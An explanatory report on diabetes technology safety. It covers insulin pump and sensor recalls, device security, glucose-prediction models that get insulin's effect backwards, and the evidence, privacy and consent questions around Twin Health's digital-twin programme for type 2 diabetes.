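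Falsely high readings are more dangerous for an automatic system than falsely low ones. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2024) reported an FDA recall of Libre 3 sensors that read falsely high, with two known injuries. If a sensor read 60 too high, Control-IQ would leave the basal rate unchanged at a true glucose from 52.5 to 100. It would stop insulin only when true glucose was heading below 10, long after the patient had lost consciousness. People who dose by hand face the same risk from a false high, but a pump can keep delivering insulin based on the false reading all night.

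### A phone app that drained the pump

In February 2024 Tandem released version 2.7 of t:connect, an iPhone app for its t:slim X2 pump. The app displays information from the pump and can request or cancel a dose, but the pump can run Control-IQ without it.

The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* describes how the app crashed, the phone's operating system restarted it, and it crashed again. This cycle caused excessive Bluetooth traffic between the phone and the pump, which drained the pump's battery. The pump could shut down earlier than its user expected, stopping insulin delivery.

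The recall covered 85,863 devices in the US. By 15 April 2024, FDA had counted 224 reported injuries and no deaths. When Tandem first wrote to customers on 26 March, it knew of one injury that had needed medical intervention, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Tandem Diabetes Care's iPhone app recall*. In August, Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) reported 107 confirmed adverse events, including two hospitalisations. Its total was lower than FDA's, possibly because it counted only confirmed high blood sugar and events that required medical intervention.

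The first repair, version 2.7.1, didn't fully work. Some customers who had installed it in March still found their pump batteries running flat, and Tandem released another version on 20 August, six months after the original faulty one.

These patients would have lost their insulin even if the dosing algorithm had been perfect. The usual fallback, preset basal rates, also failed because it runs on the same pump and battery. A safety review limited to how the software chooses doses would have missed this, since the app had no part in choosing them. The review also has to cover anything that shares power, memory or a radio link with the part that keeps the patient alive. If the pump had limited how often a phone could reconnect, the fault might have been confined to the phone.

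### Pumps that would obey a stranger

Someone could also interfere with an insulin pump deliberately. In June 2019, the FDA warned about two older families of Medtronic pumps, the MiniMed 508 and the MiniMed Paradigm. Their radio messages to and from accessories such as remote controls and glucose meters were too weakly protected. A skilled person nearby could have changed a pump's settings, making it deliver too much insulin or none.

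Medtronic couldn't adequately fix the pumps with a software update, so it recalled them and offered newer models. It estimated that about 4,000 US patients were still using them. Some patients had chosen these pumps because of the security weakness. Amateur engineers with diabetes had used the weakness to connect the pumps to dosing software they wrote themselves, before any company sold a closed-loop system.

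In 2021, Medtronic expanded a recall of remote controls for the same pumps. In September 2022, the FDA warned of another weakness in the MiniMed 600 series, which includes the automated 670G. An intruder could again have made the pump deliver too much or too little insulin, but only from nearby and in limited circumstances.

FDA knew of no confirmed injury from any of these weaknesses when it issued the warnings. On the public record, ordinary defects have hurt far more pump users than intruders have. That record may miss attacks, though, because a malicious overdose could easily be mistaken for a user's own dosing error.

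US law now makes security a condition of selling new devices. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in force since March 2023, applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must:

- have a plan to find and fix weaknesses after the device is on sale, including a way for outside researchers to report them;
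- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and supply updates on a regular schedule, or as soon as possible for critical weaknesses;
- give FDA a list of the software components in the device, including open-source and purchased ones.

With such a list, a manufacturer can quickly tell which pumps are affected when someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component. FDA can refuse an application that lacks this material. The law doesn't apply to pumps FDA authorised earlier, unless the manufacturer makes a change that requires a new application.

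The duty to supply updates addresses the 2019 problem of pumps that nobody could repair. But updates can also spread faults, as Tandem's version 2.7 did, though it was in distribution for only a month.

### Which bad readings a pump can catch

The simplest defence is a plausibility check, which rejects values that a body could not produce. If a sensor starts reading 60 mg/dL low between two readings five minutes apart, glucose appears to fall by 12 mg/dL per minute, which software can reject as too fast. The same error building up over six hours adds only about 0.17 mg/dL per minute, which the check can't distinguish from normal changes.

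An error that is present from the start is even harder to detect. If glucose falls from 200 to 150 mg/dL, a sensor that always reads 60 mg/dL too low shows a fall from 140 to 90. The change is correct, so a digital twin that checks only changes in glucose would miss the error. Over several days, the twin might detect that the patient seems to need unusually little insulin, but exercise or weight loss could also explain that.

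Missing readings create a different problem because the software has to fill the gap. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes a defect in version 7.9 of Tandem's pump software. If the sensor lost its connection and the reading at the start or end of the gap was above 255 mg/dL, Control-IQ+ filled in the glucose trend incorrectly, even if the sensor's readings were accurate, and could then give too much or too little insulin. The defect affected only 85 pumps, and Tandem told their users to turn Control-IQ+ off and let the pump follow its programmed rates.

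### Two sensors from one production line

A second measurement can catch errors that plausibility checks miss, provided it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several parts meant to back each other up.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose 1% of production batches are bad and 10% of the sensors in a bad batch read low, while every other sensor works. Overall, one sensor in 1,000 reads low. If a patient wears two sensors from unrelated batches, the chance that both read low is

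0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in 1,000,000.

If both come from the same batch, the chance is

0.01 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 in 10,000.

The second arrangement is a hundred times more likely to fail, although each sensor is just as reliable. Patients often receive several sensors in a box, so a patient would probably have two from the same batch at home. Agreement between them may also do harm, because software that compares them will treat a shared error as confirmation.

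Buying sensors from different production lines removes this cause, but two sensors of the same model still share any design mistake in their chemistry or software. A finger-prick meter is more independent because it measures blood with a separate strip, whereas the sensor measures the fluid between cells. But a person has to use it, so it provides a few readings a day and none during sleep.

Even a good second measurement won't always agree with the first. WTOP News reports that a sensor can lag behind a meter by up to 15 minutes, so if glucose is rising by 2 mg/dL per minute, two working devices can differ by 30 mg/dL. Software that treats every gap of that size as a fault will cause frequent false alarms, but a threshold of 80 mg/dL will miss a sensor that reads 60 too low. A disagreement also doesn't show which reading is correct. Acting on the lower one protects against an insulin overdose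 but may deprive the patient of insulin they need.

### Alarms that stop the insulin

A pump also checks its own parts. When Tandem's Mobi pump detects a blockage in the insulin tube, it sounds an alarm and suspends delivery until the user responds. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that certain Mobi pumps did this when nothing was blocked. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026.

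That is more than the number of serious injuries associated with the false Libre readings, and the cause here was a safety feature. The two totals can't be used to compare risk, because they cover different numbers of users over different periods. But they show that a false alarm can be a serious fault when the response is to withhold treatment.

Frequent checking makes false alarms hard to avoid. A check that runs every five minutes runs 288 times a day, so if one run in 10,000 gives a false alarm, there will be one about every five weeks. Making the check less sensitive reduces false alarms, but it then misses some real blockages, which also cut off the insulin.

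Other self-checks on Tandem pumps have stopped treatment because of parts that don't deliver insulin. The Mobi has a small motor that vibrates to alert the user. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* explains that the pump could falsely detect a failure in this motor, then stop delivering insulin and disconnect from the sensor. Tandem had reported four serious injuries by November 2025. A wiring problem in the speaker of the larger t:slim X2 could also shut the pump down, and FDA lists 59 reported injuries.

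If an insulin pump's vibration motor fails, the pump could keep delivering the basal rate and use its speaker to tell the user to replace it. A more dangerous fault might later go unnoticed if the pump can't alert its user, which is a reason to stop it, but stopping isn't safe for someone who depends on the pump.

### Dose limits, signed commands and backup supplies

Capping the amount of insulin a pump can deliver in an hour or a day limits the harm from a false high reading, a software bug or an intruder, even when nobody knows that something is wrong. But the cap has to be high enough to cover a large meal, and that much insulin can be dangerous to someone who hasn't eaten.

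The dose limit gives better protection when a separate, simpler program in the pump enforces it. PlainRecalls (2025), a website that republishes FDA records, lists a defect in Control-IQ+ that could trigger an unexpected automatic correction dose when the pump was paired with a Dexcom G7 sensor. The recall covered 122,958 units. If the faulty program also keeps count of the doses, the same bug may defeat the limit.

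A maximum dose does not protect a patient who gets too little insulin, which was the danger with the falsely low Libre readings, the drained batteries and the false blockage alarms. Limiting how long the software may withhold insulin would help with the falsely low readings. For example, the pump could resume the basal rate after two hours unless the user confirms the low with a finger prick. But if the low is real and the user is asleep, the pump would give insulin to someone already in danger.

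Signed commands deal with the Medtronic problem. The controller attaches a code to each message that only a device with the right secret key can produce, and the pump rejects any message whose code is wrong. A counter in the message prevents the pump from accepting an old command twice. These checks block commands from unauthorized devices, but they don't show whether a command is medically right. A false reading from a faulty sensor with a valid key will pass every security check, and so will a command from a controller that has miscalculated the dose.

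When the pump stops, the remaining fallback is an insulin pen or syringe, which shares no battery, software or radio link with it. Tandem told users affected by the app fault to carry backup supplies, charge the pump for 10 to 15 minutes a day, and make sure it was fully or almost fully charged before they went to sleep. A sleeping user may not hear the alarm, which stops once the battery is flat.

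## Glucose models that forecast well but get insulin wrong

An insulin pump with an accurate sensor and a full battery can still give the wrong dose if its model is wrong about what insulin does. Control-IQ at least always treats insulin as lowering glucose, because its correction factor sets how far one unit lowers it. But half of the diabetes twins that Sarani Rad and colleagues reviewed learn mainly from patients' records and have no physiological equations to ensure that insulin lowers glucose in the model.

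Developers usually judge glucose models by how closely they forecast glucose. In *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, published in October 2026, Ahmed Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether models that forecast well also respond sensibly to insulin, and found that they often didn't.

### One network for each patient

The researchers trained a separate neural network for each of 25 people with type 1 diabetes. Thirteen came from a study in Manchester and 12 from OhioT1DM, a research dataset with eight weeks of records per person. The networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a sequence step by step and carry information forward. Each took in six hours of glucose, insulin and carbohydrate data and predicted glucose five minutes ahead. To predict further ahead, it used its prediction as the next reading and repeated the step.

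The researchers trained each network on the first 60% of a person's records, used the next 20% to choose the best version, and tested that version on the last 20%. The test period therefore played no part in training or selection. They repeated everything from five random starting points (seeds), because networks trained on little data can differ by chance. Ohio is the cleaner test because they fixed the whole method on the Manchester data before they touched the Ohio data.

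The main comparison was between three versions. The plain network had no physiology built in. The second version had a directional constraint. During training, the researchers reran each prediction with 50% more active insulin and added a penalty if predicted glucose went up:

penalty = 0.10 × max(0, ĝ(1.5 × I) − ĝ(I)),

where I is active insulin and ĝ is the prediction. A matching penalty applied if more carbohydrate made predicted glucose go down. This version also trained with some glucose readings blanked out, to make it rely more on the insulin and meal data. The third version kept the blanking and dropped the constraint.

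### A rule that repeats the last reading

The plain network forecast glucose five minutes ahead more accurately than the other five kinds in the study, with a typical error of 7.00 mg/dL in Manchester and 5.02 in Ohio. The constrained network's errors were 8.86 and 12.29, so anyone choosing by short-term accuracy would pick the plain one.

At 60 and 120 minutes, a rule that predicts glucose will stay at its last reading beat every network in both groups, so anyone choosing by accuracy that far ahead would pick the rule. The networks did worse partly because they had trained on single steps, and over two hours each prediction built on the errors in earlier ones. Retraining the plain network on longer predictions cut its 120-minute error to 60.1 in Manchester and 63.5 in Ohio, but the rule's error was still lower, at 58.9 and 58.4.

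The rule takes no account of insulin, so it predicts the same glucose after no insulin as after a fatal overdose.

### The dose-response audit

To test the response to treatment, the researchers picked ten random moments from each person's test data. At each one they added 2, 4, 6, 10 or 15 units to the active insulin and ran the network two hours forward. They then fitted a straight line to the results. Its slope, the change in predicted glucose per added unit, should be negative.

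| Model | Error at 120 minutes, mg/dL (Manchester / Ohio) | Predicted change per added unit, mg/dL (Manchester / Ohio) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last reading | 58.9 / 58.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Plain network | 64.2 / 67.9 | −1.98 / −0.52 |
| Blanking, no constraint | 66.4 / 73.0 | +0.07 / +1.70 |
| Constraint and blanking | 69.3 / 72.5 | −5.24 / −3.37 |
| Constraint, no blanking | 75.0 / 88.1 | −7.06 / −7.27 |

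With blanking and no constraint, the average response had the wrong sign in both groups, and the individual response had the wrong sign for 11 of the 25 people. Adding the constraint corrected the sign for all but one person. The network with the constraint alone had the steepest response, so the correction came from the constraint rather than the blanking. That network also had the largest 120-minute error of any network in both Manchester and Ohio.

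The plain network had no constraint either, but its average response was weakly correct, although it was wrong for six people. Leaving out the constraint therefore doesn't always reverse the effect of insulin. The full constrained version's advantage over the plain network is also less clear than the averages suggest, because the difference was statistically significant in Ohio (p = 0.042) but not in Manchester (p = 0.115). The researchers checked whether the constraint helped more in people with less active insulin in their records, found no sign of it, and left the discrepancy unexplained.

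The models ranked in the same order in a similar audit that added 15 to 90 grams of carbohydrate. The constrained network predicted the wrong direction least often, and the version with blanking alone did so most often.

### Why insulin goes with high glucose

People take insulin when their glucose is high or about to rise. This can mislead even a model that has every glucose reading, as an invented example shows. On 200 occasions, a patient's glucose is steady at 180 mg/dL. On half of them, the patient has just eaten a meal and not logged it. Two hours after a dose of insulin, glucose is always 40 mg/dL lower than it would have been without the dose.

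| | Occasions with insulin | Average glucose two hours later | Occasions without insulin | Average glucose two hours later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just eaten | 90 | 240 | 10 | 280 |
| Not eaten | 10 | 140 | 90 | 180 |
| All occasions | 100 | 230 | 100 | 190 |

Insulin lowers glucose in each of the first two rows, but overall, glucose averages 40 mg/dL higher after insulin. A model without meal data will predict 230 with insulin and 190 without. These are good forecasts, because this patient's glucose does average 230 when they take insulin.

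These forecasts are useless for choosing the dose. If software gave insulin on all 200 occasions, glucose would average (240 + 140) / 2 = 190. If it never gave insulin, the average would be (280 + 180) / 2 = 230. The forecasts were the reverse, 230 with insulin and 190 without.

Statisticians call this confounding. The meal affects both the decision to take insulin and the glucose that follows, so the two move together for a reason other than insulin's effect. Statisticians write the forecast under usual care as E[Y | A = a], the average outcome Y among cases where someone chose action a. The prediction under a changed action is E[Y | do(A = a)], the average outcome if the action were set to a in every case. A model has treatment-response validity if it gets the second quantity right, but a test on held-out records checks only the first.

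Logging every meal would only partly help. Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, point out that people usually take insulin with food, in doses nearly proportional to the carbohydrate. The records therefore contain few meals without insulin and few doses without a meal, so a network tends to learn the combined effect of food and insulin.

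Automatic pumps create the same pattern, because they add insulin when glucose is high or rising. *From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) measured this on virtual patients from the UVA/Padova simulator, treated by a simulated Control-IQ. In the ordinary records, background insulin and later glucose had a correlation of +0.45. When the researchers changed the insulin themselves and kept everything else the same, the correlation was −0.93.

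### Newer networks make the same mistake

Ibrahim and colleagues tested only LSTMs that predict one step at a time, and warn that their results may not apply to newer designs such as transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots. Other researchers have tested some of these designs.

Namazi and Shakeri trained five deep networks, including transformer-based ones, and a standard statistical forecaster on the simulated records. They then ran each virtual patient twice with different insulin, which is impossible with a real patient. When background insulin changed, the six models usually predicted the opposite of the true effect, getting its direction right in only 5% to 10% of cases. They did better on single doses, at 48% to 86%.

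In *PMB-NN*, Zhang, Que and Wang (2026) found something similar in records from 25 real patients on automated insulin delivery. They added a two-unit correction dose at moments when glucose was at least 180 mg/dL and checked that the forecast didn't rise. An LSTM typically passed this test 1% of the time and a transformer 41%. A network trained to match a simple set of physiological equations passed 85% of the time. Forecasting error did little to predict these differences. Where the records included background insulin, every network's average 30-minute error was between 15.8 and 17.5 mg/dL, and the network with the smallest error passed only 11% of the time.

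*SSMCGM-Stream* (2026) describes another recent design, in which added insulin first raises predicted glucose and then lowers it. The paper cautions against reading this as cause and effect, because only about a third of the cases were correction doses taken on their own.

### The right direction and the wrong dose

A glucose model can forecast accurately even if it has the effect of insulin backwards. Prendin and colleagues trained two LSTMs on one patient's data, with almost equal 30-minute errors of 21.4 and 21.7 mg/dL. The slightly more accurate one had learned that insulin raises glucose. The researchers then used each network in a program that suggests correction doses, and replayed five post-meal periods in simulation. The program never suggested a dose when it used the reversed network, so time in range stayed at 61%, compared with 81% using the other network. This was only one patient,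 and giving no dose was a fairly mild failure. If the patient's glucose had been low, a program using the reversed network to find the dose that returns glucose to target could have chosen more insulin.

A model can get the direction of insulin's effect right and still get its size wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues say their audit establishes neither the size nor the timing of the response. The Manchester patients' recorded insulin sensitivity averaged 32 mg/dL per unit. Under the study's assumption about how quickly insulin wears off, about half of a dose acts within two hours, so the slope should be somewhere near −16. The constrained network's slope was −5.24, about a third of that.

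A program using that network to lower glucose by 50 mg/dL in two hours would choose about 9.5 units of insulin, which would eventually lower glucose by about 300 mg/dL in a patient of average sensitivity. This is a rough calculation from group averages, but the error is dangerous because a model that underestimates the effect of insulin will recommend too much insulin. Zhang and colleagues' physiology-guided network also responded weakly, with two extra units lowering its one-hour forecast by only about 4 mg/dL.

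The simulated patients allow a direct test of dose choice. The statistical forecaster predicted the direction of a single dose's effect correctly 86% of the time, the best result among the models Namazi and Shakeri tested. But when it had to choose among 14 dosing options, it found the best one in 6% of episodes, about the same as picking at random. The best network found it in 31%. Scoring stopped after four hours, which may have favoured large doses by missing low glucose later on, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

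A better audit would therefore check more than the sign of the predicted response to insulin. *Interventional Flow Matching* (Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Lee and Shakeri, 2026) proposes testing whether the response has a plausible size, the right direction and the right ranking of doses. The test doesn't require an exact glucose prediction for a new dose, because exercise, stress and illness make that unrealistic.

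### What old records can prove

*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) calls a twin "interventionally correct" if its predicted range of outcomes matches reality for every possible sequence of actions. The paper shows that no one can certify this from ordinary records without strong assumptions, for example that nothing unrecorded influences both the treatment and the outcome. The unlogged meals in the invented example break that assumption.

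Records can still be used to show that a twin is wrong. Suppose a patient's glucose always stays between 40 and 400 mg/dL, and averaged 230 on the 100 occasions when the patient took insulin. On the other 100 occasions, we don't know what the average would have been with insulin, but it must also lie between 40 and 400. If the patient had taken insulin every time, the overall average would have been between (230 + 40) / 2 = 135 and (230 + 400) / 2 = 315. This rules out a twin that predicts 120, whatever the patient ate, but not one that predicts 230, even though the true average is 190. Cornish and colleagues extend this kind of reasoning to whole sequences of treatments.

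Deliberately varying the treatment shows its effect much more clearly. If a coin toss had decided when the patient took insulin, the recorded glucose levels would average close to 190 with it and 230 without it. Small random changes in dose are realistic to test in diabetes because the results appear within hours. Such experiments are much harder to arrange for a treatment that a patient receives only once.

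### Matching the evidence to the use

*Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support* (Vallée, 2026) proposes that the evidence a twin needs should depend on what people use it for.

| Use of the twin | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Display, teaching, monitoring or short-term forecasts | Accuracy, calibration, usability, and robustness to problems such as missing data |
| Comparing or recommending treatments, doses or timings | All of the above, plus stated uncertainty, stable updating, tests under changed clinical practice, "what if" answers that respect known causes and effects, errors weighted by the harm they could do, and off-policy evaluation where possible |
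| Influencing real treatment decisions | All of the above, plus a prospective study of what happens when people use it |

Calibration means that events the model gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Off-policy evaluation uses old records to estimate how a new decision rule would have performed, so confounding can distort it too.

Vallée also wants every twin to come with a short validation statement that specifies the patients, decisions and time horizon the twin covers, how it expresses uncertainty, and the conditions in which nobody should rely on it. For the plain network in the Manchester study, an accurate statement would cover five-minute forecasts for 13 people and rule out any use in choosing insulin. That would be a useful warning to an engineer who saw only the 7.00 mg/dL error and wanted to connect the network to a pump.

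The proposal is one researcher's non-binding synthesis of existing methods. It describes twins as companions to clinicians and has no separate level for software that acts alone. It also sets no pass marks, so a developer whose model has a slope of −5 when the correct slope is −16 must still decide how much closer it has to get before the model may suggest a dose, and how much closer still before it may give one.

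## A type 2 diabetes programme run from a patient model, and the data it collects

Twin Health, a Californian company, sells a type 2 diabetes programme that uses a model of each patient's metabolism to give daily advice on food and exercise. As a patient's glucose improves, clinicians take them off drugs. Healthcare Innovation's *Using ‘Digital Twins’ to Address Chronic Metabolic Conditions* lists the employer Walmart and the insurer HCSC among the company's partners.

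A bad prediction about lunch does much less harm than a bad insulin dose, but this model needs far more data than an insulin pump does. Lisa Shah, the company's chief medical officer, says in TechTarget's *How digital twin tech could boost type 2 diabetes outcomes* that the sensors gather 3,000 data points per person per day, or over a million a year. The data cover glucose, weight, blood pressure, activity, sleep and stress, and patients also log their food.

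### What the app decides and what clinicians decide

The model mainly predicts how far a patient's glucose will rise after a particular meal. *One-year outcomes of a digital twin intervention for type 2 diabetes* (Shamanna, Erukulapati and colleagues, 2024) describes a version used in India that bases this prediction on more than 200 inputs. The app colours each food green (recommended), orange or yellow (eat in moderation) or red (avoid). Patients can scan a barcode in a shop, or photograph a meal and see a predicted glucose curve. The app may suggest a smaller portion or a walk afterwards.

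Patients' logs of walks and meals have the same confounding problem as insulin records, but a mistake here usually leads to nothing worse than an unnecessary walk or a high glucose reading after lunch.

The app sends this advice automatically, and the patient can ignore it. In the main trial, it sent up to 15 recommendations a week, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Randomized Clinical Trial Demonstrates AI-Supported Coaching Program Improved Outcomes*. Human coaches added their own advice in chats, daily for the first ten days and then as needed, and held regular video calls. Licensed clinicians supervised every medication change.

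Withdrawing drugs is the riskiest part of the programme. In India, doctors stopped mealtime insulin at the start and halved the background dose, then cut it further based on glucose sensor readings. A sensor that reads too low, like the ones Abbott warned about in 2025, would make a patient look ready to stop a drug they still need. A laboratory HbA1c test doesn't depend on the sensor and could reveal the error, but patients had this test only every three months for most of the trial.

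### The Cleveland Clinic trial

The best evidence for the programme is a randomised trial published in August 2025, *Type 2 Diabetes Pharmacotherapy De-Escalation Through AI-Enabled Lifestyle Modifications*. Pantalone, Xiao and colleagues assigned 100 adults to the programme and 50 to usual care for 12 months. Participants had lived with diabetes for about nine years, and their average HbA1c was 7.2%. The main target was an HbA1c below 6.5% with no glucose-lowering drug except metformin, the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes.

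| Result at 12 months | Programme | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the main target | 71.0% | 2.4% |
| Average change in HbA1c (percentage points) | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Average change in weight | −8.6% | −4.6% |
| Left the trial early | 12 of 100 | 2 of 50 |

The gap between 71% and 2.4% exaggerates the effect on glucose, because meeting the target also depends on which drugs doctors prescribe. The programme aimed to take patients off drugs, unlike usual care. ITZine's *Цифровой двойник*, a Russian news article, reports that use of GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes Ozempic, rose from 52% to 63% in the usual-care group. Those 63% could not have met the target however low their glucose was. In the programme group, use of these drugs fell from 41% to 6%.

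The change in HbA1c is better evidence. Patients in the programme lowered their HbA1c by a percentage point more than the others did while taking fewer drugs, which is impressive. Dropouts don't explain away the 71% success rate. Even if that figure covers only the 88 people who finished, and all 12 who left missed the target, about 62% of the original 100 reached it.

Some of Twin Health's claims go further than the trial results. One registered secondary outcome was reaching the target without any glucose-lowering drug, and the abstract reports no significant difference on it. The company advertises "Rx-free remission" in 19% of patients, but that figure includes patients who may be taking metformin, a prescription drug. In a later press release, Twin Health (2026) says that 85% of participants stopped GLP-1 drugs. The number of users fell from 41 to 6, so the 85% applies only to participants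 who had been taking the drugs, and about 35 of the 100 participants stopped.

The abstract and Cleveland Clinic's two public accounts of the trial don't include the number of adverse events, a serious omission when clinicians are withdrawing insulin. They also don't identify the funder. The registry copy in trials.co's *Randomized Controlled Trial of Digital Twin Precision Treatment* (2021) lists Cleveland Clinic as sponsor (the organisation responsible for the trial) and Twin Health as collaborator. Shah, Twin Health's chief medical officer, co-wrote the paper.

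### Would it work without the model?

The programme gave patients a glucose sensor, an activity watch, a smart scale, a blood pressure meter, a coach and a plan for reducing their drugs. Usual care added none of these, and everyone knew which group they were in. Any of the additions could have produced some of the improvement. Mills (2026) points out in *Doctor visits leave blind spots. AI is filling them in* that the trial evaluated the programme as a whole.

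To isolate the model's effect, researchers would need a comparison group with the same devices, coaches and drug plan but ordinary dietary advice. Trials can compare one component. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) describes one that compared an AI-led prevention programme with human-led ones.

Diet may account for much of the fall in HbA1c. Shamanna and colleagues cite a 1.3-point fall in a very-low-carbohydrate diet programme run by another company, Virta Health. That matches the fall in the Cleveland trial, although the Virta study wasn't randomised and its patients were different.

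Longer follow-up may not settle the question. According to MedPath's *Randomized Controlled Trial of Digital Twin Precision Treatment*, usual-care patients could switch to the programme after the first year, which removes the comparison group.

### Nineteen people and a daily text message

A smaller trial came closer to testing a model's advice by itself. *Human-in-the-loop AI predictive digital twin to extend virtual precision diabetes care* (Wang, Faruqui and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people with type 2 diabetes who were already on a diet and recording their food, weight, steps and glucose. For three months, ten of them also received a daily text with a meal plan and activity advice, and the other nine did not.

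A neural network predicted the next day's glucose and weight, and a search program looked for the food and exercise with the best predicted results. The researchers fitted the network to four groups of patients, defined by diet and kidney disease, so it wasn't a twin of any one person. A nurse or other trained reviewer checked every recommendation before it went out and scored it from 1 (appropriate) to 1,000 (clinically inappropriate). The search program used these scores to avoid advice similar to what reviewers had scored as inappropriate.

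The reviewer mattered because the published scoring rule can favour dangerously low glucose. The program looks for the plan with the lowest score. Predicted glucose between 70 and 130 mg/dL adds nothing to the score, while a prediction outside that range adds the predicted glucose multiplied by the reviewer's score. With equal reviewer scores, a dangerous prediction of 40 therefore scores better than a mildly high 140, and the program would choose the more dangerous plan unless it found one in the safe range. The researchers suggest that a table of past scores could replace the reviewer in future, which would remove the person best placed to notice this flaw.

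The group that received messages lost 5.87 pounds on average and the other group lost 3.57. The researchers call this difference significant in the abstract, but the p-values in the results compare each group only with its own starting weight. They included only people with complete records for the whole study, which leaves out anyone who gave up. They concede that they can't separate the effect of the model's advice from the effect of getting a message every day.

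### 1,853 patients and no control group

Shamanna and colleagues, some of whom work for Twin Health, followed far more people. Of 1,985 who joined the Indian programme in 2022, 1,853 completed a year. Their average HbA1c fell from 8.1% to 6.3%, and the number on insulin fell from 166 to 10. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of this the programme caused. People often join such a programme when their glucose is unusually high or they are ready to change their habits, so some might have improved anyway.

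The study reports how long patients' glucose was very low, which the public accounts of the Cleveland trial leave out. Time below 54 mg/dL rose from 2.7% to 4.3% of the day, or from about 39 minutes to 62. The usual clinical goal is under 1%. The researchers recorded no severe or symptomatic lows. They note that sensors tend to exaggerate lows and that the patients with the most low readings were not on insulin or sulfonylureas (pills that make the body release insulin).

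Doctors used the same readings to decide when to cut drugs, so if the sensors did read too low, some patients may have lost a drug too early. The fall in average laboratory HbA1c shows that most patients were not harmed by this, but a few could have been harmed without changing the average much.

### Fewer drugs, and who benefits

Kevin Pantalone, who led the Cleveland trial, argues that doctors usually tell patients to "watch their diet and stay active" without giving them the means to do it. He thinks frequent personal feedback keeps people going between appointments. He describes a participant who could go on long hikes again because he no longer had to carry injection supplies. Wang and colleagues add that clinics are short of staff and text messages can reach people who rarely see a diabetes educator.

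ITZine puts the cost of GLP-1 drugs at $1,000 to $1,500 per person per month, and Twin Health estimates that its weight and prediabetes programmes saved employers $7,532 per employee over two years.

Twin Health is paid when patients reach agreed results, one of which is taking fewer drugs. This rewards the company for withdrawing a drug even when the patient might benefit from staying on it. Some GLP-1 drugs and SGLT-2 inhibitors protect the heart and kidneys of patients at high risk, whatever their glucose level. SGLT-2 inhibitor use in the Cleveland programme group fell from 27% to 1%, but a one-year trial of 150 people is too small to show whether heart attacks or kidney failure became more common. Pantalone says he isn't arguing against GLP-1 drugs, especially for patients who also need them for conditions such as chronic kidney disease.

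The monitoring can be a burden, since some people find daily weighing distressing. A more independent assessment may come from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which plans to publish an evaluation of digital diabetes tools in 2027 (Pennic, 2026, *PHTI Launches New Digital Diabetes Evaluation Centered on GLP-1s and CGMs*).

### What the readings reveal

The data used to personalise the advice also reveal details of a patient's private life. A month without daytime meals suggests that the patient is observing Ramadan. Sleep times show night shifts, and changes in weight and resting heart rate can suggest a pregnancy before the patient has told anyone. A patient who agreed to share glucose readings may not have expected to share these details.

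ITZine reports that employers receive only combined figures on participation and results, and that the company says it follows US health privacy law. Combined figures protect people's privacy well in large groups but poorly in small ones. If ten employees weigh 90 kg on average, and the average rises to 92 kg when an eleventh joins, the employer can work out that the newcomer weighs 11 × 92 − 10 × 90 = 112 kg.

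Removing names from the full records doesn't make them anonymous either. Suppose a company shares 100,000 nameless records, and someone knows that a colleague in the data ran a half-marathon on one date, took an overnight flight on another and had a fever on a third. If each event fits one record in 100, and the events are unrelated, the expected number of other people who match all three is

100,000 × (1/100)³ = 0.1.

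The matching record is therefore probably the colleague's, and it also contains their drugs, weight and meals. Replacing the readings with weekly averages would hide the three events but also remove the detail researchers need to predict the response to a meal.

### Consent for a use that didn't exist yet

In May 2026 Twin Health announced that it would also use its twins to manage when people come off GLP-1 drugs. Employers choose the coverage rules, and one option is "program-gated access", which appears to mean that employees must join the programme to get the drug through their health plan.

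Someone who joined earlier for advice about food would not have expected that their glucose and weight records could now influence whether they keep a drug. New members can read about this use before they agree, but refusing may cost them $1,000 a month or more, which makes their consent less free.

Asking again before each new use would help, but people tend to approve repeated requests without reading them, and a company can't easily remove one person's influence from a shared model it has already trained.

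### What US and European law covers

The main US law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The European Union's is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

| Question | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply? | Health insurers, most healthcare providers and their contractors | Almost any organisation that handles data about identifiable people |
| When do records stop being protected? | When the holder removes 18 kinds of identifier, or an expert finds the risk of identification very small | When nobody could reasonably identify the person |
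| Can the holder use them for something new? | Yes, without consent, for treatment, payment and running the service; most marketing and sales of data need written permission | Only if the new purpose is compatible with the old one or has its own legal basis, with more freedom for research |
| What can a departing patient demand? | A copy, but generally not deletion | A copy and, in many cases, deletion |

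The biggest gap in HIPAA is that its protection depends on which organisation holds the data. It covers a glucose record in a clinic but usually not the same record in a fitness app that a person buys for themselves. The Federal Trade Commission and some states partly fill this gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, gives consumers a right to have such data deleted.

European law treats health data as sensitive whoever holds it, but its limits are also changing. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data can fall outside the GDPR for a recipient who cannot realistically identify the people it describes. A detailed physiological record may itself be enough to identify someone, as the half-marathon example shows. From March 2029, the European Health Data Space will require many holders of health data to make it available for approved research unless the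 patient opts out.

### If the patient leaves or the company is sold

A European patient can ask for their sensor readings in a form that another company can use. Regulators read this right as covering data that the person supplied or a device recorded, but not what a company inferred from that data. The patient can therefore take a year of glucose readings to another company, but may have to start again there without the twin that was fitted to them.

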